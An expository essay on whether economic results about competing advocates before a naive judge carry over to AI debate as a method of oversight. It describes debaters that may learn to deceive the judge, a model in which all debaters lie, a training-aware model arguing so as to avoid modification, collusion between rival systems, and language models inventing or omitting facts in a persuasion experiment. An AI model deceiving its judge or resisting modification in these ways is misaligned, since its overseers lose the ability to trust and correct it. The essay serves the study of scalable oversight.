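# Do economic guarantees about competing advocates hold for AI debate?

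## Disclosure games and AI debate

AI debate is a proposed method of supervising artificial intelligence on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue before a human judge, who picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The hope is that telling the truth will be the surest way to win. When the proposal appeared in 2018, economists had been studying for more than three decades how sellers, litigants and lobbyists persuade people who know less than they do. They had shown that, under certain conditions, competition between such advocates brings out the truth even when the listener does not know to be suspicious. Whether the same result holds for trained debaters and human judges depends on how many of those conditions AI debate meets.

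### The disclosure game

In a disclosure game, one or more informed parties (the advocates) know things that a decision maker (the judge) does not, and they care about what the judge decides. Each advocate chooses which facts to show the judge. Advocates can withhold facts but cannot invent them, because they can make only verifiable claims, also called hard evidence. These are statements that an advocate can make only if they are true, or that the judge can check at once. When the advocates are sellers and the judge is a buyer, economists call this a persuasion game, the subject of *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008).

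Suppose a town council wants to buy a bus and two manufacturers compete for the order. Both manufacturers have seen every test report on both buses. Each can show the council any report or withhold it, but neither can forge one. The council reads the reports it receives and then chooses a bus. Economists call the outcome full revelation if the council chooses the bus it would have chosen after reading every report, even if it saw only some of them.

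The ban on forgery matters a great deal. *Verifiability and effective persuasion* (2023) contrasts Paul Milgrom's 1981 model, in which an expert may hide information but not misstate it, with Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 "cheap talk" model, in which the expert may say anything. Under Milgrom's rule, a single advocate can be enough if the judge is sceptical and everyone knows that the advocate is fully informed. The judge will assume that any withheld information hurts the advocate's case, so the advocate does better by disclosing it. A naive judge takes proven facts at face value and never asks what the advocate left out, so a lone bus maker would show him only the flattering reports.

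Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between advocates does not in general protect an unsophisticated judge as suspicion protects a sceptical one, though it can if the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed. This partly supports a long tradition in political and legal thought, noted by Gentzkow and Kamenica, that favours competition as a safeguard. That tradition has served to justify freedom of the press, limits on media ownership and the adversarial trial.

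### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game with similar roles. Two AI debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximize its chance of winning.

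"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have settled on Bali after Bob's first statement, or on Alaska after Alice's reply. Either decision would have been too early. The debate should continue until one debater no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind. It follows only one line of argument through all the possible considerations, so a debater who abandons her answer halfway ("Wait, no... Hawaii!") loses, because she has conceded that her opponent's objection was good.

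These rules don't require anyone to lie. Unlike a barrister, who has to argue for his client, each debater chooses which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one. Debaters are rewarded only for winning, not for deceiving the judge in itself.

The debaters learn by self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go programs, in which a model improves by competing against copies of itself. Both sides can run on the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which keeps them equally strong. Equal strength matters because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent cannot rebut. After training, the developer can ask the model for an answer without a debate. Researchers have since trained language models this way, as in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

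All of this rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that, in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that ordinary training methods will lead debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can and keep them close to that behaviour, and that the resulting systems will be about as capable as ones trained without any safety measure. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from later that year, questions whether the claim holds outside "domains of easily fact-checkable statements".

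The first experiment was well within such a domain. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with an image classifier as the judge. The classifier received only six pixels of each image, and when those pixels were chosen at random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, two programs with access to the whole image each declared a digit, one true and one false, then took turns revealing pixels to support it. The honest side won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% with random selection to 85.2% with debate.

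These are large gains. But debaters could mislead only by their choice of pixels, not by lying about them, so the experiment was a disclosure game with a machine as the judge. It supports the central claim in the setting economists had already studied, but does not show what happens when debaters can say anything.

### What counts as a solution

Those hopes are about how debaters behave once neither can improve. Game theory calls such situations equilibria, and the MNIST result can illustrate most kinds of them. A win scores +1 and a loss −1, so an honest player who wins 88.9% of the time against a liar averages 0.889 − 0.111, or about 0.78. We assume that if both players are honest, or both lie, each wins half the time. In each cell, Alice's average score comes first.

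| | Bob is honest | Bob lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice is honest** | 0, 0 | +0.78, −0.78 |
| **Alice lies** | −0.78, +0.78 | 0, 0 |

The game is zero-sum because the two numbers in every cell add up to zero. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing only their own. The only equilibrium here is for both players to be honest, and a player who switches to lying drops from 0 to −0.78. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. By being honest rather than lying, Alice gets 0 instead of −0.78 if Bob is honest, and 0.78 instead of 0 if he lies.

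If the 0.78 were negative, lying would be dominant, and the only equilibrium would have both players lying. In this small game, the central claim is that this number is positive, and the number depends on the rules. When Irving and colleagues let the liar adapt its story during the game, the honest side's win rate with four pixels fell from 85.2% to 59.7%, a score of about 0.19. In the games where the honest side also had to move first, it won only 51.0%.

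The equilibrium score, however, is zero in both versions. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debate as a formal game and relies on a standard theorem that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give a player the same expected score, called the value of the game. If the rules treat both debaters alike, that value is zero whether they have learned to be truthful or to deceive, so a developer who watches only the win rates cannot tell which they have learned.

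Most games have no dominant strategy. Suppose Alice has two arguments and Bob has two rebuttals, each of which defeats just one of the arguments. If they choose at the same moment, then in the only equilibrium both choose at random and each wins half the time. If Alice must commit to an argument first, Bob picks the rebuttal that beats it and she always loses. This second outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits, expecting the other to see the commitment and make the best reply. Alice loses because she commits to one definite argument. If she could commit to a coin toss instead, Bob could do no better than when they chose at the same moment. The pixel game showed a similar effect. In the looser four-pixel debates, the honest side won 68.4% of the time when the liar had to open and 51.0% when the honest side opened.

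How useful a guarantee is depends on its solution concept. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a theoretical paper on debate rules, defines a protocol (the debate's rules and rewards) as successful if the answering debater is right on almost all questions in every equilibrium. The definition covers every equilibrium because training might settle on any that exists, including a dishonest one. A proof that honesty is a dominant strategy would be more useful, because a dominant strategy is the right one against any opponent, and in self-play each debater faces an opponent that keeps changing and seldom plays its best.

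### Why anyone wants a guarantee

People can train a simulated robot to do a backflip by watching its attempts and approving the better ones, but they could not have trained a champion Go program by approving its moves one at a time. Kovařík and Carey note that some of those moves looked wrong to human experts. Debate is meant for questions like this, where people cannot reliably judge an answer directly. A novice cannot tell whether a Go move is good, but can watch two strong programs play on from it and count the score at the end. OpenAI's plain-language account, *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses.

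The same feature makes the method hard to test. The questions for which people would need debate have no answer key, so nobody can count how often the winner was right. Experiments on questions with known answers help, but someone still has to argue that the results apply to harder questions and to debaters far more skilled than the judge. A theorem could supply that argument if its assumptions fit the case. The 2018 proposal had no such theorem for human judges and trained models, and OpenAI said that nothing guaranteed optimal play or correct statements. Irving and colleagues also knew of no theory to explain why self-play should converge. They describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because there are none left to expose, and then lose to the first one that starts lying again.

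The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that runs a research fund called the Alignment Project, is among those seeking help from economists. One page of its research agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, cites the classic work on verifiable disclosure and cheap talk. It lists as an open problem how advocates with their own goals would choose what to reveal in a debate, and includes the question "Under what assumptions do these protocols fail?" It also calls for work on which equilibrium concept suits AI systems, on debaters and judges with limited reasoning ability, and on collusion between systems meant to oppose each other. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and announced its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries.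 An AISI grant also partly funded *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), which draws on the economics of rival persuaders.

### Given advocates and trained ones

AISI's agenda also identifies the main obstacle to applying the economic results directly to AI debate. Economists usually take the advocates' preferences and knowledge as given. They assume, for example, that the bus makers want the order and have read the reports, and then work out what follows. The developer of a debating system has to produce both the preferences and the knowledge by training.

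*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026), a short theoretical paper, shows how much the outcome of a debate can depend on the debaters' preferences when these are taken as given. The debaters take turns announcing their answers to a question with two possible answers. Each wants the human judge to adopt its answer, shares the reward with any other debater that gave the same answer, and very slightly prefers that the judge be wrong. The judge is naive and simply adds up the evidence, which slightly favors the truth. The debaters all tell the truth if there is an even number of them and all lie if there is an odd number.

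With only two debaters, on opposite sides, the slightly stronger evidence for the truth decides the outcome, so a liar loses to a truthful opponent and both prefer to tell the truth. With three, the majority wins whatever the evidence. Suppose the first debater tells the truth and the second lies. The third can then give either side the majority and will share the reward with one partner either way, so its slight preference for human error leads it to lie. The second debater foresees this and lies, the first foresees both choices and lies too, and the judge hears only the wrong answer.

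A developer can try to train away such a taste, which a town council cannot do with bus makers. Kovařík and Carey accordingly count the debaters' incentives among the designer's choices, along with the permitted answers and the rule for ending the debate. But the designer influences those incentives by setting a reward, and which preferences a system acquires from it is a separate question. AISI adds that a model aware of being in training may want to avoid modification, and may argue with that in mind.

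The debaters' knowledge raises a similar difficulty. In Kovařík and Carey's basic model, the debaters see the true state of the world before they begin. Actual debaters know what they learned in training, which includes more than the facts of the case. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) assumes that large models start out with extensive knowledge of how people judge questions and learn more during self-play. Self-play is meant to make a debater good at finding flaws in an argument, but on this assumption it also teaches the debater which flaws the judge is likely to miss.

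## Why opposed advocates reveal everything to a naive judge

The proof behind the economists' guarantee is only a few lines long. As an example, suppose a court has to award damages, and the right award equals the true loss, a whole number from 0 to 10 in thousands of pounds. The plaintiff and the defendant both know the loss, but the judge doesn't. Economists call the loss the state, meaning a description of the facts complete enough to settle the right decision.

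A claim in this model is a set of states. If the states run from 0 to 10, "at least 6" is the set from 6 to 10, and "at most 6" is the set from 0 to 6. The textbook *Game Theory* (Bonanno, 2015) describes the version that Milgrom and Roberts analysed for a single seller. Chance picks a state x from a finite set X. The seller sees x and asserts A, a subset of X that must contain x. An advocate who asserts the whole set from 0 to 10 rules nothing out, which amounts to silence. If she asserts the set containing only 6, she has completely proved that the state is 6.

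The judge keeps only the states that appear in both advocates' claims. The true state is always among them. When more than one amount remains possible, he needs a decision rule to determine what to award.

### A lone plaintiff and a sceptical judge

Suppose that only the plaintiff appears, and that the judge awards his best estimate of her loss. A plaintiff who lost 10, the largest possible amount, will prove it, because any vaguer claim would let the judge confuse her with plaintiffs who lost less. The judge can therefore infer that a plaintiff who hasn't proved 10 lost 9 or less. A plaintiff who lost exactly 9 now has the strongest remaining case, so she has the same reason to prove it. The reasoning repeats at 8, at 7 and so on, until every plaintiff's loss is revealed. Economists call this unravelling. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, trace it to papers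 that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981.

The judge can read each claim in the way least favourable to whoever makes it, without retracing these steps in every case. In Bonanno's example, a sceptical shopper takes "not more than 30% fat" to mean exactly 30%. If the judge likewise takes "at least 6" to mean exactly 6, the plaintiff gains nothing by being vague. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, shows that if the advocate can prove any true fact, and always gains when the judge thinks better of her case, every equilibrium has the same outcome as if the judge had known the state.

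A judge needs to know a lot to be this sceptical. The least favourable reading of "between 4 and 8" is 4 if the plaintiff says it and 8 if the defendant does, so the judge must know what each advocate wants. He must also know that the advocate could have proved more, or he will punish people for failing to present evidence they never had. Milgrom and Roberts therefore assume a judge who is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant facts and the parties' preferences. They conclude that competition may be unnecessary with such a judge.

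Real decision makers often fall short of this. Montero and Sheth (2019) report in *Naivety about hidden information* that earlier experiments found people too trusting about information withheld from them, and that unravelling failed as a result.

Even a sophisticated judge can go wrong when he has only two possible decisions. Lipman considers a buyer who must take or leave a good at a fixed price. Suppose the price is 4 and the good is equally likely to be worth 2, 5 or 8 to her. Its average value is 5, so she buys if the seller says nothing. A seller whose good is worth 8 could prove it, but he will make the sale anyway. So every seller keeps quiet, the buyer correctly infers nothing from the silence, and one time in three she pays 4 for something worth 2.

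In another equilibrium, the buyer refuses any good that the seller hasn't proved to be worth the price. She then makes no mistakes, but nothing in the game guarantees that the players will reach this equilibrium. The difficulty matters for AI debate because a debate judge also chooses between two options.

### Adding the defendant

Now suppose the judge is naive and awards the midpoint between the lowest and highest amounts that nobody has ruled out. The true loss is 6.

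| Who speaks | What they prove | Amounts still possible | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nothing | 0 to 10 | 5 |
| Plaintiff only | At least 6 | 6 to 10 | 8 |
| Defendant only | At most 6 | 0 to 6 | 3 |
| Both | At least 6, at most 6 | 6 | 6 |

The plaintiff can't get more than 8 by making true claims, because the lowest amount still possible can't be above the true amount, 6, and the highest can't be above 10. Similarly, the defendant alone can't push the award below 3. This judge is off by 1 with no advocate, by 2 with only the plaintiff and by 3 with only the defendant, so hearing one advocate leaves him further from the truth than hearing neither.

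When both advocates are present, the judge is as naive as before, but he awards the right amount because each side rules out the amounts that the other wanted him to consider. Once the defendant has proved "at most 6" and the plaintiff has proved "at least 6", no true claim by either side can move the award away from 6.

The result doesn't depend on the midpoint rule. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarize Milgrom and Roberts's point that full revelation is the only equilibrium if, in each state, some advocate wants that state to be known. In the damages case, the defendant wants the truth known if the award would otherwise be 8, and the plaintiff wants it known if the award would otherwise be 3. So it is enough that the advocates have opposed payoffs, meaning that for every wrong decision, at least one of them would prefer the right one.

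To prove this, suppose the advocates claim A₁ and A₂ and the judge is about to decide wrongly. At least one advocate, say the first, would prefer the right decision. She can replace A₁ with {x}, a complete proof of the true state x. A₂ must also contain x, so x is now the only state the two claims share, and the judge decides correctly. The first advocate gains by changing only her own claim, so the original claims were not an equilibrium. Therefore, no equilibrium leads to a wrong decision. An equilibrium does exist, because if both advocates prove x, neither can change the judge's mind by proving less.

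This argument doesn't depend on what the judge infers from silence. It works whether he is naive, sceptical or somewhere in between, and he needn't know what the advocates want. It also protects the buyer who paid 4 for something worth 2. If a rival would rather she kept her money, he will prove that the good is worth only 2, and she won't buy it. However, the guarantee covers only her decision. When the good is worth 5, she rightly buys it but may never learn that it isn't worth 8.

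The proof assumes that each advocate settles on one claim. If they choose their claims at random, each must still do at least as well on average as she would by proving the state. If the game is also zero-sum, each must do exactly that well on average. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) makes the same point about advocates who commit to their disclosures in advance. But the average can be right even if the award is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so a proof for random claims needs a further step.

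### The five conditions

The argument uses five assumptions, and each has a counterpart in AI debate.

| Condition | In the damages case | Counterpart in AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claims cannot be false | Neither side can forge a document | Debaters can write anything, so the opponent or the judge has to catch what is false |
| A complete proof exists, and the judge can take it in | The documents together fix the loss at 6, and the judge can read them | Some exchange short enough for a person to follow has to settle the question |
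| The advocate whom the mistake hurts has the proof | The defendant holds the evidence that the loss was no more than 6 | The debater who would gain from correcting the judge has to be able to find the flaw and show it |
| For every wrong decision, some advocate prefers the right one | The defendant prefers 6 to 8, and the plaintiff prefers 6 to 3 | Training has to produce a debater that wants to correct the judge whenever he is about to go wrong |
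| The judge decides correctly on proven facts | He awards 6 when 6 is the only amount left | A person who has seen a sound and complete case for the right answer has to choose it |

If any one of these fails, the plaintiff may keep her award of 8. Suppose first that she can forge documents. She can answer the defendant's evidence with a false invoice for 8, and the judge has to guess which to believe. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) models two informed rivals with conflicting interests and finds that some misreporting occurs in every equilibrium even when misreporting is costly, as long as the cost isn't prohibitive.

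The complete proof may also not exist. Lipman gives the example of someone with $20 in her pocket. She can prove that she has at least $10 by showing the money, but she can't prove that she has no more hidden away. Similarly, receipts can prove that the plaintiff lost at least 6, but perhaps no document can prove that she lost nothing else. The defendant then has no answer to "at least 6", and the naive judge awards 8 even though the two sides are still fully opposed. A sceptical judge would have awarded 6 after hearing the plaintiff alone.

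Even if the document exists, it helps only if the advocate who benefits from it can produce it. If the plaintiff has the only report that shows she lost at most 6, she has no reason to produce it, and the defendant may not know where to find it. The proof also assumes that the judge is competent, though unsuspicious. A defendant with the report gains nothing by showing it to a judge who will award 8 anyway, perhaps because he feels sorry for the plaintiff or can't follow the accounts.

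### When interests are not opposed

The remaining condition is about what the advocates want, and having two of them doesn't ensure it. If an insurance company will pay the award, the defendant may not care whether it is 6 or 8, so he may not present the evidence he has, even though the judge would accept it.

Fierce rivals can also fail the condition. Suppose both buses offered to the town council have bad brakes, both manufacturers know this, and the council would do best to buy neither. The second manufacturer shows the council the brake report on the first bus, and the council, being naive, buys the second. The first manufacturer could reveal that the second bus is no safer, but he has lost the order either way, so he gains nothing by speaking up. The manufacturers have opposed interests in which bus the council buys, but neither gains if it buys none. A guarantee requires that, for every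 mistake the judge could make, some advocate would be better off under the right decision. This includes mistakes that benefit one advocate and leave the other indifferent.

Milgrom and Roberts found that even without opposed interests, competition between advocates can reduce or remove a judge's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication if he is trying to advance the advocates' welfare. The same proof suggests why. Suppose an arbitrator wants the decision with the largest total benefit to two business partners. The right decision is worth 5 to each of them, and a wrong one is worth 7 to the first partner and 2 to the second. The second partner will object and can prove that the decision is wrong. Any wrong decision has a lower total benefit, so at least one partner must be worse off under it and will always have a reason to object.

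Milgrom and Roberts conclude that in other settings the judge needs both competition and sophisticated scepticism to decide well. A sceptical council would have treated the missing brake report as bad news and kept its old buses. Without scepticism, competition can make matters worse. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two drug companies that set their disclosure policies in advance and tell consumers less as rivals than they would if they colluded.

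### Refutation instead of proof

The five conditions are sufficient for the guarantee, but weaker evidence is sometimes enough. In the damages case, neither side had to prove the loss alone, because their two partial claims together ruled out every figure except 6. Lipman gives an example with much less evidence to illustrate a line of work he began with Seppi in 1995.

In his example, the plaintiff's lawyer has no evidence. The defendant's lawyer can choose one incorrect amount of damages and prove that it is wrong, but she can prove nothing else. The plaintiff's lawyer names a figure first. The defendant's lawyer then presents her proof and names her own figure. If she has refuted the plaintiff's figure, the judge awards hers. Otherwise he awards the plaintiff's.

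Suppose again that the true loss is 6. If the plaintiff's lawyer asks for 8, her opponent proves that the loss isn't 8 and says it is 0, and the judge awards 0. If she asks for 6, her opponent has nothing to refute and the judge awards 6. Asking for less than 6 would only lose her client money, so she tells the truth. Lipman points out that the judge gets the right answer without knowing what either lawyer wants or what amounts are possible. But the result requires the defendant's lawyer to speak second, because if both lawyers spoke at once, he would have to choose which figure to rule out before knowing which one the plaintiff's lawyer had claimed.

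This judge accepts an unproven claim because a well-informed opponent has failed to refute it. In this respect, he resembles the judge in an AI debate more than the judge who receives complete proofs does. His rule is safe only under the model's assumption that the defendant's lawyer can refute any false figure the plaintiff's lawyer might name.

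## What stands in for verifiable claims

The two lawyers in Lipman's example argued under a ban on forgery. A language model can invent a contract clause as easily as it can quote a real one. Economists would call such a debate cheap talk. If two advocates with conflicting interests can say anything without penalty, the judge learns nothing from them, as Vaccari (2023) points out in *Competition in Costly Talk*, the later version of *Competition in Signaling*. Debate designers therefore add checks that catch some false statements, but each check leaves other statements unchecked.

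### Checks on what debaters say

The simplest check is a search for quotations. Suppose two debaters argue about a short story that the judge hasn't read. Whenever a debater marks words as a quotation, a program searches the story for those exact words and shows the judge whether it found them. Researchers have used this check in debates on reading-comprehension questions. It exposes invented quotations, but it doesn't check what the words mean in context. If the story contains the sentence "'I never loved him,' she lied," a debater can quote the first four words and pass, so the opponent has to supply the last two. The program also can't confirm that the story never mentions something, because no short quotation shows that, and it can't help with questions of interpretation, such as why she lied.

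A judge can also check some claims by having a computer run code. If a debater claims that a program sorts any list correctly, the opponent can run it on a list that it gets wrong, and the judge only has to look at the output. Ten successful runs wouldn't prove the claim, but a formal proof would, because a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the ones before it. A person still has to decide whether the formal statement captures the question, which the checker can't do. For example, a proof that a program's output is always in order doesn't show that the program sorts correctly, because a program that returns an empty list every time also meets that condition.

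Cross-examination is meant to catch a debater changing what a word means during a debate. For example, a debater might argue that a drug is "safe", meaning at first that it has killed nobody and later that it has no side effects. Asking the debater what it meant is little use, because by then it can pick the definition that helps its case. But the developer can start a separate copy of the model, show it the debate only up to the point where the word first appeared, and let the opponent question that copy. The copy can't fit its definition to the later turns because it has no access to them. Courts can't question a human witness this way. The judge then compares the copy's answers with the debater's. If they agree, the debater is consistent but may still be wrong, because training can teach every copy to give the same false answers. The test also can't expose an inconsistency if the copy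 answers "I don't know".

In recursive debate, the debaters split a claim into subclaims, pick one and repeat until they reach a statement the judge can check directly, such as whether a particular cell in a budget contains 412. Formal debate protocols also end in a human judgement of this kind. The judge checks only that cell, so he depends on the opponent to have steered the debate to a false figure if the budget contains one.

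### How much an advocate must be able to refute

Like the plaintiff's receipts in the damages case, most of these checks can show that something exists but not that it doesn't. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) studied a similar situation, in which several informed advocates speak in turn and each can prove some facts but not others. They found conditions under which a judge can always reach the right conclusion while knowing very little about the advocates' preferences or strategies. They also found that if the judge knows only that the advocates' preferences conflict, "surprisingly little provability is needed", because someone will always have a reason to correct a mistake.

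The judge can do this with the same kind of rule as in Lipman's example, which is to believe any claim unless another advocate refutes it (Mathis 2008, *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion*). The rule is useless with a single advocate. Mathis shows that a single advocate who always wants to look better needs positive proof that his case is at least as good as he claims.

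Refuting a claim means showing evidence that could not exist if the claim were true. Some false claims can't be refuted this way. *Implementation with partial provability* (Ben-Porath and Lipman, 2012) gives the example of a person who may or may not be able to play the piano. If she can, she can prove it by playing a piece. If she can't, she can only make random noises, which a good pianist could also make. So she can refute the claim that she can't play by playing, but nothing she does can refute the claim that she can.

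A judge can still get the answer right if he puts the burden of proof in the right place. Suppose two advocates disagree about whether a woman can play a tune, and either of them can ask her to play. The judge concludes that she can't unless one of them gets her to play one. If she can, the advocate who says so can prove it by asking her. Otherwise the judge correctly concludes that she can't, and nobody has to prove a negative. But the judge has to know which claim would produce evidence if it were true. The naive judge in the damages case didn't know this, and the plaintiff's receipts led him to award too much.

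Any such rule is limited by a condition that Ben-Porath and Lipman call measurability. If two situations call for different decisions, at least one advocate must have different evidence available in them. They prove that this is necessary whenever the advocates' preferences are the same in every situation. If the evidence is also the same, the advocates are playing the same game in both situations, so the judge can't expect different outcomes. A debater whose only goal is to win has preferences of this kind, so no debate format will help it reveal a fact that doesn't affect what either side can show. A debater that disliked lying for its own sake would be different, because its preferences would depend on the truth.

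Some debates easily meet the condition. A losing move in Go has a winning reply, which the opponent can play. If a program does not always work, some input makes it fail, and a false mathematical generalization has a counterexample. Debates about what a text contains also meet the condition if the judge requires anyone who says a passage exists to quote it, and assumes the passage is absent if no one does.

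Some debates can't be settled by claims a judge can verify. Two readers of a story may agree on what it says but disagree about why a character lied, and both can quote the same lines, so the quotes don't show who is right. Forecasts have the same problem because the evidence that would settle them doesn't exist yet. If nobody has tested whether a new compound is toxic, a debater who knows the answer by inference may have only that inference to offer.

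AI debate fits Lipman and Seppi's model better than a courtroom does in one respect. Their model, as Ben-Porath and Lipman note, gives all the advocates the same ability to prove things. Litigants rarely have equal ability, but two copies of one AI model reading the same documents nearly do.

### Fines for false claims

Ben-Porath and Lipman also show that a judge who can impose large enough fines can get the right decision whenever measurability holds, even if he knows almost nothing about what the advocates want. To apply their simplest scheme to the pianist, suppose no decision is worth more than 100 to anybody. She says whether she can play, and a second person, who knows the truth, may challenge her. If he does, she pays 150, plus 5 more if she doesn't play. The challenger receives 150 if her performance, or the lack of one, contradicts what she said, and pays 150 if it confirms it.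 The decision follows her original statement whether or not she is challenged.

Once he challenges her, she will play if she can, to save the 5, so he gains by challenging a false statement and loses by challenging a true one. She foresees this and tells the truth, so he doesn't challenge her and no one has to pay.

A developer could impose similar fines by deducting reward during training. But both sides lose 150 when a challenge is mistaken, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Ben-Porath and Lipman can generally balance the payments only by adding a third party to receive the fines.

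The scheme also withstands forgery, as long as forgery costs something. If faking a performance costs more than 5, the pianist won't do it, and the judge can make the 5 as small as he likes, so any positive cost is enough. But a language model loses nothing by typing that the performance took place, so a developer has to create a deterrent, for instance by penalizing a debater whenever a check catches it in a false statement. Even if the check caught only one forgery in fifty, lying would carry an expected penalty.

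### Two rivals who can afford to lie

Without such fines, it is not enough that lying lowers the liar's payoff. In Vaccari's model, two senders with conflicting interests know how good one option is compared with another. Each privately reports a number to the decision maker, who then chooses an option. Nothing is deducted from a sender's payoff for a true report, and the deduction for a false one grows with its distance from the truth.

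Suppose a town council is deciding whether to replace its old bus. The new bus scores −1, which means it is slightly worse than the old one. The dealer wants the council to buy the new bus, and the garage that services the old bus wants the council to keep it. Each gains 3 from winning and loses 1 for every point by which it misstates the score. When their reports conflict, the council follows whichever is further from zero, as Vaccari's decision maker does when the two sides are evenly matched.

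If the garage honestly reports −1, the dealer can win by reporting +1.5, a lie that costs him 2.5 and brings him 3. If the garage expects this, it can report −2 at a cost of 1. The dealer then gains nothing by going higher, so he may as well tell the truth, which costs him nothing. But if he tells the truth, the garage doesn't need to exaggerate, so it goes back to reporting −1, and the dealer can lie again. Neither side can settle on one report. In equilibrium, each sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, and the council buys the worse bus when the dealer lies and the garage is honest.

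In this model, the council knows what both sides want and what lying costs them, and it can tell from two conflicting reports that at least one side is exaggerating. But a bus that scores slightly above zero could produce the same two reports if both sides exaggerated, so the council can't infer the true score. Vaccari finds equilibria in which the decision maker never errs, but they depend on odd beliefs, such as that a sender who makes an unexpected report has deliberately harmed himself. Under more sensible beliefs, those equilibria disappear, leaving an essentially unique one in which information is lost.

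The binary choice seems to be part of the problem. Vaccari contrasts his result with a model by Emons and Fluet in which the judge can choose any number. In that model, the two parties exaggerate in opposite directions by predictable amounts, and the judge subtracts the exaggeration. An AI debate that ends with the judge picking a winner is closer to the council's binary choice.

It may matter more that Vaccari's senders report in private. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) finds that no private arrangement for consulting several senders is both efficient and collusion-proof, but that publicly consulting senders with conflicting interests, one after another, achieves both. AI debate has that form, since each debater answers statements that everyone has seen.

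### Costs of disclosing and of concealing

Telling the truth may also have a cost for advocates. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) considers advocates who can't lie, may have no evidence, and can't prove it when they have none. If neither disclosing nor concealing has a cost, each advocate discloses exactly what he would have disclosed as the only advocate. A cost of disclosing and a cost of concealing change this in opposite directions.

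Under their theorem, when two people with different beliefs will see the same new information, each expects it to move the other, on average, towards his own view. Suppose an advocate's evidence makes his client's case 60% likely to be right, and the judge would put it at 40% if the advocate kept quiet. Showing the evidence gains him 20 points, so he shows it if the disadvantages of doing so amount to 15 points. Now suppose a second advocate will reveal a separate piece of evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. The first advocate expects this to raise the judge's estimate from 40% to about 47% on average, even if he says nothing himself. Showing his own evidence would now gain him only 13 points, so he keeps it back.

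If an advocate instead loses 15 points by concealing evidence, the same arithmetic shows that a second advocate helps the judge. Suppose the judge would put the case at 40% after seeing the evidence and at 60% after silence. A lone advocate gains 20 points by hiding the evidence, which is more than the 15 he loses, so he hides it. With a second advocate present, he expects the judge to settle at about 53%. Hiding the evidence then gains him only 13 points, less than the 15 he loses, so he discloses it.

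When concealment is costly, an extra advocate always helps the judge, because he brings his own information and leads the others to disclose more. Kartik and colleagues find a similar effect when falsifying is costly, since an advocate gains less from a false report when the judge has better information from other sources. When disclosure is costly, the other advocates may withhold information worth more than what the new advocate adds. This can leave the judge worse off, even if the new advocate's bias is opposite to an existing advocate's.

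Debate rules can discourage either disclosure or concealment. A strict word limit discourages disclosure because each quotation takes up words that a debater could have used for something else. A developer can discourage concealment by penalizing a debater when its opponent exposes an omission.

### Language models that know what the judge can check

Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, tested how language models behave when a listener can check only part of what they claim. One model, the sender, knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and half of these facts are checkable. The sender chooses which facts to state, truly or falsely, and adds a short persuasive message. A second model, the receiver, can check a few of the claims, with a penalty for checking, and then estimates all the facts. The sender gains if the receiver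 gets some facts right and overrates others. If a fully reliable check contradicts any claim, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion. The experiment has no rival sender, so it shows the effect of checking without competition.

Mahmud and colleagues varied the amount of checking with Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver. When they removed every check and made claims free, the sender's false claims increased sharply. When they gave the receiver the true value of every fact the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped inventing things and left out the unfavourable facts instead. The receiver was most accurate with full checking and least accurate with none. As the theory of a lone advocate would predict, verification removes lies but leaves omissions, which a rival is supposed to correct.

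In a tournament, each of five models also played both roles against all five, with 90 games per pairing at each size. These are the results with 12 facts, where the receiver could make two to four checks.

| Model | Facts left out | Distortion of checkable facts | Distortion of uncheckable facts | Accuracy as receiver | Cost of checks | Score as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
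| GPT-5 mini | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

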